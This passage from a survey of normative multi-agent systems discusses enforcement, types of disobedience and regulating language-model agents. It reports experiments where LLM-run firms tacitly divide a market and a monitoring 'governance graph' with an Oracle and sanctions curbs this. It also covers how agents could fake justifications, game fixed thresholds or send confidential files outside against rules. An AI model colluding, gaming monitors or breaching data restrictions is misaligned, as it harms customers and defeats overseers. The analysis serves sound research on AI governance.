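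Declarations would give agents a reason to lie. In the 2019 version, the mechanism never considers a fine more than one unit above the highest fine that any driver would pay. If every driver claimed to be unwilling to pay anything, the fine could never exceed 1, and drivers who would pay 1 or 2 could go on speeding. Learning from behaviour is safer, although a driver who expects the mechanism to do this might behave well until the fine comes down.

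### Four kinds of disobedience

For this mechanism, a violation is a data point. A driver who speeds to get a passenger to hospital counts the same as one who speeds for fun. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that an organisation should also take account of the reasons. They define *disobedience* as the intentional violation of a norm and distinguish four types:

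| Type | Example | Agent's argument | Agent's attitude to publicity and sanction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time. | no justification | hides the violation and wants to avoid the sanction | sanction, and a check on monitoring |
| Exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. | a justification | doesn't mind publicity and expects no sanction | sanction waived or reduced |
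| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images that show how to check for breast cancer. | an explanation of why the norm should change | wants publicity and accepts the sanction | sanction, and a record for reform |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off their wealth. | none | wants both | sanction, but no record for reform |

Slavkovik and colleagues treat unintentional violations separately. An agent that didn't know about a norm may have a valid excuse and receive a milder response, and the organisation may learn that it should explain the norm better.

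They are particularly concerned about digital environments, where it is easy to replace a norm with a technical barrier. If a platform blocks every banned image before anyone sees it, compliance is perfect but civil disobedience is impossible, so its operators may never learn that the ban obstructs cancer screening.

### Monitoring, assessment and response

In the proposed architecture, the norms determine whether a violation occurred, and a separate enforcement policy determines the sanction and which arguments the organisation accepts. Waiving the taxi's fine therefore doesn't change the speed limit or erase the violation from the record.

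Each case contains the evidence, the agent's account of what happened and any argument it offers. The organisation first checks which norms applied and whether the agent violated one. If information is missing or inconsistent, it tries to complete the record before going further. It then applies the following tests in order and stops at the first that succeeds:

1. The agent offers a justification that the organisation can validate, and the policy allows a waiver. This is an exception.
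2. The agent offers a valid excuse. The violation is unintentional.
3. The agent has made the violation public, gives a valid explanation, presents the act as a protest against the norm and accepts the sanction. This is civil disobedience.
4. The agent has made the violation public, offers no argument, shows signs such as boasting or repeated provocation, and treats the sanction as the point of the act. This is trolling.
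5. Everything else is direct disobedience.

The last stage sends the case to the matching response. If new evidence arrives later, the organisation records the reclassification openly.

### How an agent might choose to protest

Slavkovik and colleagues also describe how an agent could decide whether to disobey. The agent compares its options in pairs. Each reason has two weights, one for how strongly it supports an option and one for how strongly it counts against the alternative. An option is *acceptable* against another if the support for it is at least as strong as the case against it. It is *decisive* if the case against the alternative is stronger than the support for the alternative.

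In the example of the banned images, the agent can obey, post them discreetly or post them as an open protest. Compared with obeying, protest has 8 points of support, from public health, the prospect of reform and the agent's integrity. It has 3 points against it, so it is acceptable. Obeying has 5 points against it and 4 for it, so protest is also decisive. Protest beats discreet posting by one point as well, 4 to 3, so the agent protests.

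The weights are illustrative, and a one-point change in either comparison would be enough to stop protest from being decisive. Little of this reasoning reaches the organisation in this example. It receives only a public post, a statement of protest and an apparent willingness to accept a ban, and another agent could produce the same record for different reasons.

### What an agent would gain by pretending

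An organisation that sees only behaviour can't distinguish principled disobedience from opportunism. Slavkovik and colleagues assume that the organisation knows nothing about how agents work internally, and they point out that observing an act doesn't establish the intention behind it. Their tests rely on what agents say. At a minimum, an argument is valid if it is relevant, consistent with the agent's account and not contradicted by reliable evidence, a standard that a convincing liar can meet.

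Whether an agent gains by lying depends on the type of disobedience it claims. Suppose a taxi company saves 3 euros per trip by speeding. The fine is 100 euros and the police catch 1% of violations, so the expected fine is 1 euro and the company gains 2 euros per trip. If it posed as a civil disobedient, it would have to announce each violation and pay every fine, so it would lose 97 euros per trip. Requiring protesters to accept the sanction is therefore a good defence against agents that only want to avoid fines.

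It is a much weaker defence against agents that want to change the norm for their own benefit. If a higher speed limit were worth a million euros a year to the company, it could stage 1,000 protests for 97,000 euros. Each protest would include a reasonable argument about empty roads and good visibility, and would be recorded as a call for reform. A driver with a better argument but little money could afford far fewer protests.

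Falsely claiming an exception is even more attractive. The company would need to invent a medical emergency only when the police caught one of its taxis. It would pay nothing if the claim succeeded, and if the claim failed, the case would count as direct disobedience, with the same fine as if the company had made no claim. The architecture includes no penalty for a false justification, so every opportunist has a reason to try one. A designer could add a norm against false claims with its own sanction, and require evidence, such as a hospital record, before waiving a fine.

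The test for trolling is also easy to evade, because it applies only to agents that offer no argument. A troll can avoid being classed as one by adding a few sentences about unjust speed limits. If its explanation passes and it meets the other conditions, it even gets onto the reform record.

Slavkovik and colleagues handle such problems mainly by being conservative. An agent gains nothing from an unproven claim, and doubtful cases count as direct disobedience. This limits false claims but disadvantages honest agents that can't prove their case or explain themselves well. They acknowledge that the architecture assumes an infallible organisation, and leave procedures for contesting its decisions to future work. They also leave out whistleblowers, who may have good reasons to stay anonymous and would then fail the test for civil disobedience.

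They did not test the architecture empirically, arguing that a toy system would reveal no more about its weaknesses than conceptual analysis. That seems doubtful, because even a small simulation with agents that lie when lying benefits them would show how quickly false emergencies and staged protests accumulate under different policies.

### Who may change a norm

The architecture sends protests to a governance review, but doesn't specify who conducts it or what would persuade the reviewers. The other approaches differ in who decides. Under Tinnemeier and colleagues' rules, the designer decides in advance. On the ring road, a central component decides automatically, using objectives set by the city council, and drivers influence it only through the effects of their driving. In a framework by Miralles and colleagues, which Dell'Anna and colleagues describe in the extended version of their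 method, several assistant agents each propose changes based on similar past cases and then vote.

The reasons for a violation matter a great deal when choosing a sanction, but less when judging whether the norm is a good one. The taxi that speeds on an empty road does so selfishly, and Slavkovik and colleagues conclude that such a case is no reason to change the norm. But if thousands of taxis do the same and nobody is worse off, the limit may well be too low. Data on outcomes can show this whatever the drivers' motives, and a company can't distort the data just by writing better arguments.

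However, outcome data cover only what the organisation has decided to measure. A platform that tracks complaints and advertising revenue wouldn't discover from its own figures that a ban on certain images leads to cancer being diagnosed later. Someone has to tell the platform, and a public protest is one way to do so.

It would be safer to have protests trigger an investigation, and to make any change to the norm depend on its findings, than to relax the norm automatically after, say, 500 recorded protests. With an automatic rule, the taxi company would know exactly how many fines it had to pay to get a higher speed limit.

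## Language-model agents under written institutions

Many software agents now choose their actions with a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text in response to a written prompt. The developer describes a task in English, the model outputs an action, and a surrounding program carries it out. Normative AgentSpeak(L) implements a prohibition by suppressing the plans that would violate it, and N-2APL needs a duration and a priority for every plan. An agent built on a language model has no plan library, only the model's learned numerical parameters, so it has no plan rules to suppress or priorities to edit.

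A developer can still put a norm in the prompt, but the norm, like a social law, works only if the agent obeys it. The alternative is to regulate the agent from outside. AMELI and 2OPL need only an agent's messages or actions, so they could regulate a passenger that runs on a language model just as well as one written in AgentSpeak.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for outside regulation because a model may acquire goals its developers didn't intend and may ignore written rules that obstruct those goals. They also argue that agents which behave well alone may still collude when they interact. These are good reasons not to rely on the prompt, but unintended goals can also undermine sanctions, because a fine deters an agent only if it wants what the fine takes away. Blocking an action works whatever the agent wants.

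### A market that two firms can divide between them

In a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on collusion. They simulated a *Cournot market*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on total output. Their set-up follows a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which language models divided such a market without communicating or being told to collude.

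There are two firms and two products. Firm 1 can make product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. Each can make up to 100 units per round. In Lin and colleagues' version, if the firms together produce *Q* units of a product, its price is

*P* = 100 − *Q*/2

The following outcomes can be calculated from these numbers:

| Outcome | Firm 1 makes (A, B) | Firm 2 makes (A, B) | Price of each product | Profit per firm |
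|---|---|---|---|---|
| competition | 46.7, 26.7 | 26.7, 46.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| market division | 60, 0 | 0, 60 | 70 | 1,800 |
| equal restriction | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 70 | 1,500 |

The competitive outcome is the *Cournot–Nash equilibrium*, where neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. If each firm instead leaves one product to the other, both earn more and customers pay more.

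A language model runs each firm. Its prompt contains an instruction to maximise long-run profit, up to 30 rounds of market history, and notes the model wrote in earlier rounds. The model replies with a quantity for each product. The firms can't send each other messages, but each can see what the other has produced.

### The governance graph

The institution takes the form of a *governance graph*. Its nodes are the states a firm can be in, and its arrows are the allowed changes between them. The main sequence is

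Active → Warning → Fined → Suspended

A warning costs nothing. A fine takes 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars, and the rate rises with repeated violations. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed number of rounds. Firms return to Active when their warnings or suspensions expire. A fined firm can return to Active by diversifying its output, which also earns credits that reduce its fines.

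Before the first round, the system writes the graph to a machine-readable file called the *manifest*, which also contains the fine rates, the time limits and the procedure for choosing an arrow. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Each firm's prompt includes a notice about its current status, and the firms choose their quantities.
2. A program called the Oracle examines the public market history. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at once, quantities that stay unusually similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that concentrate on one product.
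3. If these signals cross fixed thresholds, the Oracle opens a case for a probable violation.
4. The procedure in the manifest uses the case and the firm's current state to request a move along one of the arrows.
5. A program called the Controller checks that the manifest allows this move, applies the sanction and records everything in a log that only permits additions.
6. The market sets prices and profits.

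The Oracle applies ordinary numerical tests, and no language model is used in detection or sanctioning, so anyone with the manifest, the log and the right version of the software can replay a decision.

Most of these parts have counterparts in the older languages:

| Governance graph | Older counterpart |
|---|---|
| manifest | the specification file that ISLANDER exports |
| quantities, prices and market shares | brute facts |
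| the Oracle's test for a probable violation | counts-as rule |
| a firm's state, such as Fined | institutional fact |
| the penalty attached to an arrow | sanction rule |
| suspension | regimentation |
| Oracle and Controller | the 2OPL interpreter |

These states describe the standing of one firm, whereas the states in ISLANDER belong to a conversation. An active firm can choose any feasible quantities, including collusive ones. The graph also keeps a record of past conduct, so a firm that stops dividing the market remains under warning until the warning expires. The basic version of 2OPL instead derives violations from scratch after every action.

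The designer writes each norm in six fields: who it applies to; whether it obliges, permits or prohibits; the conduct; the object of that conduct; the condition; and the consequence. The central norm obliges every firm to choose its quantities independently. If the Oracle finds evidence of collusion, the firm moves from Active to Warning.

Whether a firm decides independently depends on how it reaches its decision, which the Oracle can't observe, so the institution instead enforces a norm about market patterns. This norm resembles those that Alechina and colleagues adapted to imperfect monitors, but lacks their guarantee that a reported violation is real. A firm could be fined for specialising heavily even if its only reason was that one product is cheaper for it to make.

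### When the fine is large enough

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a sufficient condition for deterrence:

*p* · *S* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the probability that evidence leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the market above, dividing the products adds about 356 dollars to each firm's profit per round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 dollars costs the firm 630 dollars. If each round is treated separately, the institution would have to impose this fine at least 56% of the time to offset that gain. At the 100% rate, imposing the fine 20% of the time would be enough.

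The firms can't easily make this calculation. Their prompts contain the short notices but not the manifest, and a firm that receives its first warning learns only that violations may lead to penalties or suspension. It can discover the size of the fines from experience, but only after it has broken the norm.

### Results with and without sanctions

The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the firms received no rules. In the second, their prompts contained a fixed text that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a constitution. It prohibited collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, and warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but violations had no institutional consequences. The third condition used the governance graph.

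The experiments used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with either the same model running both firms or a different model running each. Each of the six resulting configurations had 15 runs per condition, making 90 runs per condition.

The main outcome measure is a *collusion tier* from 0 to 4, based on how specialised the firms are and how far one firm dominates each product, relative to what would happen under competition. Under competition, each firm devotes 64% of its output to its cheaper product. A run falls into tier 4, "severe", if a firm devotes more than about 84% of its output to one product.

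| Measure | No rules | Rule in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Market concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (the more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Combined profit per run, in dollars | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

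The governance graph has a large effect on the mean tier. Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two means by the typical spread of the results, is 1.28 compared with no rules and 1.21 compared with the prompt. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. The mean tier fell in all six configurations. If the graph had no effect, all six would change in the same direction with probability 2/64, or about 3%.

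The rule in the prompt had little effect on average, but its effect varied by model. It reduced the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

Across the 90 runs under the governance graph, the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took at least one enforcement action in 81 runs. It suspended firms only 12 times and denied 244 other requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. A typical firm therefore seems to have tried to divide the market, received a penalty and then changed course.

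### Did the institution stop collusion or specialisation?

The collusion tier measures who makes which product, not how much customers pay. In the market table's third outcome, both firms restrict their output equally, charge 70 dollars and earn more than they would under competition. But neither firm specialises or dominates a product, so this outcome would fall into tier 0, "no evidence". The Oracle might still detect that the firms' quantities are suspiciously similar, but the tier would not show collusion.

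The firms without rules certainly divided the market, but they may have gained little or nothing from doing so. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a "profit excess" of 26.6 for these firms. That figure matches the combined profit from the whole run, divided by the competitive profit from a single round (2,889 dollars), minus one, so it depends mainly on how long the run was. Over 28 rounds, two competitive firms would have earned 80,889 dollars, slightly more than the average for the firms without rules. One published notice comes from round 25, so the runs lasted at least that long, and those of Lin and colleagues lasted 50 rounds.

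The experiment is good evidence that the institution can change a pattern of behaviour it monitors. The evidence that it protected customers is much weaker, because the published comparison doesn't include prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without complying with the purpose of those thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out contracts and new competitors, among other things.

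It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the sanctions. The notices included advice to "diversify across commodities" and the number of further rounds of good conduct that firms needed. The rule in the prompt never changed and provided no feedback. The prompt also contained an instruction to maximise profit, which conflicts with a ban on dividing the market when division is profitable. A fairer test of sanctions would include a condition with the same notices and advice but no fines. The institution had another advantage because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose its settings after pilot runs, although they collected new runs for the final comparison.

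Even the fines reach the model only as text and numbers in its next prompt. One notice from round 25 stated that penalties "are being applied" at a rate of 100%, but the most recent penalty it listed was from round 11, so the firm might have responded to the warning rather than to any current loss. Fines can work in this market because the prompt asks the model to maximise profit, much as an N-2APL programmer ranks the sanctions an agent should avoid. A model with another goal might treat fines as irrelevant.

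### When a rule in the prompt is enough

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions in a prompt don't reliably bind agents under pressure to maximise an objective. But *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports a case where a prompt worked very well. A planning agent needs a specialist to process a confidential file. It can use an internal specialist or get a better result from one at another organisation, but it must not send the file outside without approval or authorised redaction.

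The main study used four models and 384 episodes per condition:

| Condition | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| no rule | 46 (12.0%) |
| brief rule in the prompt | 27 (7.0%) |
| detailed rule in the prompt | 0 |
| detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) |
| software guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 (5.7%) |
| software guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 |

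The detailed rule left much less to interpretation than the brief rule because it specified that summarising, translating or relabelling a file doesn't remove the restriction. Agents never violated the detailed rule in 384 episodes, but this result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. In a separate test with reworded tasks, agents violated it in 1.7% of episodes.

Agents also gave up little by complying. The forbidden route was worth 10 points and the approved external route 9, so complying reduced an agent's payoff by at most a tenth, whereas a firm that competes in the market gives up about a fifth of the profit available from division. A clear rule about a single action is also easier to follow than a rule about the joint result of many decisions. An agent knows when it is sending a file outside, but market division is a pattern that two firms produce over several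 rounds.

Two conditions had no violations. Agents with the detailed rule never attempted a forbidden transfer, while agents under the successful guard made such attempts in 51 episodes and the guard blocked them all. In 44 of these episodes, the agent then found an allowed way to finish. The AgentSpeak-style passenger in Aştefănoaei and colleagues' test got stuck when the organisation blocked its only remaining step, but a language model can often devise another plan without a rule for that situation.

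The other guard's rule was sound, but the guard failed because ordinary processing of the file could change the permission record, the brute fact on which the rule relied. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) describes a filter with a similar dependence, which decides whether an agent may receive information from a shared knowledge base partly according to the agent's declared purpose. In a synthetic test, the filter blocked all 78 notifications that broke the data rules, but this result assumes that the agents' declarations were true.

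Publishing a norm can also have side effects. In a separate experiment by Abdullah X, four agents shared a limited amount of computing power, and the system counted no request above 30 units. Agents that needed less than 30 and aimed to maximise total welfare requested exactly 30 in 2 of 256 cases when the prompt didn't mention the limit, and in 16 of 256 when it did. A few agents seem to have treated the limit as a suggested amount. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced these requests to zero.

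### Can language models recognise norms?

A language model that understands a notice can respond to an unfamiliar sanction, whereas N-2APL requires a programmer to list sanctions in advance. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested whether models can recognise norms, violations and responses to them.

The short stories covered five everyday norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six versions. In two, someone follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, someone violates it and receives no response, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, a bystander also punishes others for failing to respond to the violation. That punishment enforces a *metanorm*, a norm about enforcing norms, like the rule in NPL(s) that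 sanctions Bob if he doesn't collect a fine.

Five models received all 30 stories both as text and as four-panel comic strips. They answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was, whether anyone violated it and whether anyone scolded the violator. Two of the paper's three authors agreed on the correct answers, and two outside evaluators checked the answers for one norm each.

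| Models | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.41% |
| LLaMa-4 Maverick (lowest) | 92% | 76.66% |
| average of all five | 95.33% | 83.58% |

Across text and images, the median score was 95.8% for violations but only 75% for metanorms. To recognise a metanorm, a model has to identify the original violation, the person who punishes it and the bystanders who should have done so. Language models would need this ability to supervise other enforcers in an institution.

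The high averages are less impressive than they look. Six of the eight questions require a yes or no, and a program that always answered "no" would be right on 69% of those. GPT-4o also wrote the stories and drew the comic strips, which may have given it an advantage. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the littering test with images from another model and GPT-4o still did best, which reduces the concern about the images but not about the text. All five norms are familiar, so the models had probably encountered them many times in training.

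*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that advantage by using invented, arbitrary norms. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or similar place where the other agents already follow a hidden norm, such as queueing in a zigzag or using only certain doors. A red X appears on any agent that violates the norm. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. It must then complete new tasks without violations, in the same place and in an unfamiliar one, where the shortest route always breaks the norm.

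Li and colleagues found that the best language model they tested completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the low score isn't limited to older systems. Models could sometimes correct their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but learned little from watching others comply or receive sanctions.

This is a good argument for written institutions. Human communities often rely on newcomers to notice what others get punished for, but these models need the norm stated explicitly. It also suggests that fining one firm may do little to deter others, even if they can all see the fine.

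### Norms in English and norms in code

A designer who writes norms in English doesn't need to know a formal language, and can use concepts such as "misleading" that are hard to define in code. But different models may interpret the same sentence differently, and nobody can prove in advance what an English norm will do, whereas Dastani and colleagues could do this for the train station norms.

*LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) presents genRTEC, a method that uses a language model to translate an English description into rules for the Run-Time Event Calculus, a formal language for describing how events change facts over time. An ordinary program, rather than the language model, then applies the rules to the stream of agents' actions. Kouvaras and colleagues argue that asking a language model to reason about every action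 would be too slow and expensive in a large system.

Here is an invented rule in this language:

```
initiatedAt(fined(P) = true, T) <-
    happensAt(enter(P), T),
    not holdsAt(ticket(P) = true, T).
```

Passenger `P` becomes fined at time `T` if `P` enters the platform at `T` without a ticket. The fine stays in force until another rule ends it, as brute facts do in 2OPL.

Suppose "passengers may not be on the platform without a ticket" is translated into a formal rule that applies only at the moment of entry. The rule looks right, but it misses a passenger whose ticket expires on the platform. Someone who can read the formal language still has to check it, but they can do so once, before the system runs, and the rule will then apply the same way every time.

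Kouvaras and colleagues tested genRTEC on protocols for electronic commerce, voting and argumentation, and in four other application areas. They compared the generated rules with versions written by hand and reported high accuracy with no loss of speed. They also measured how closely the two versions matched, to estimate how much a person would have to correct.

Some norms are hard to formalise because their meaning depends on the situation. For legal rules about AI agents, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes using fixed clauses for prohibited terms and outcomes, and a separate evaluator for questions such as whether a message is misleading. This keeps uncertain judgements out of the fixed rules, but the evaluator can still be wrong, so an agent would need a way to challenge its decisions.

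### Norms for teams of programmers and agents

A language-model agent can also be given a plan library again. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that work with people to write, test and release software. The agents are programmed in AgentSpeak, but their plans can call a language model to judge whether a feature is feasible or to write its code.

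A component called the normative reasoner checks the agent's goals, filters out plans that violate a norm and monitors the agent's actions. For example, it would reject a plan that writes a secret access key into the program. If the agent accidentally recorded users' internet addresses, the reasoner would detect and remove them. It would also have to check whatever the language model writes, because a plan containing only the step "write the code" doesn't specify what the code will do.

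A norm is a short record in a standard data format. This one requires the testing agent to check finished code for privacy leaks:

```
{subject:    CodingAgent,
 object:     TestingAgent,
 antecedent: task_status(T, implemented),
 consequent: test(T, "privacy leaks")}
```

Unlike the conditional norms in 2OPL and N-2APL, this record has no deadline or sanction. With no deadline, the testing agent could postpone the test forever without violating the norm. Dam and colleagues also use *commitments*, in which one agent promises another that it will bring something about once a condition holds. A broken commitment can trigger a remedy, such as giving the task to someone else, but the commitment still has to specify when it counts as broken.

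People on the team would make commitments in ordinary English. In one example, a team leader says, "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours", referring to a proposed change to the code. The system translates this into a commitment to review the change within 24 hours, provided someone has submitted it. The leader's 24 hours start when they speak, but the formal version doesn't specify when they start. If the system counted from a submission made the day before, the leader could be in breach almost immediately.

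Dam and colleagues have implemented the core of the individual agents. The norms that govern a whole team, the commitments between people and agents, and tests with professional developers are future work, so there is no evidence yet that such teams write better software or break fewer rules.
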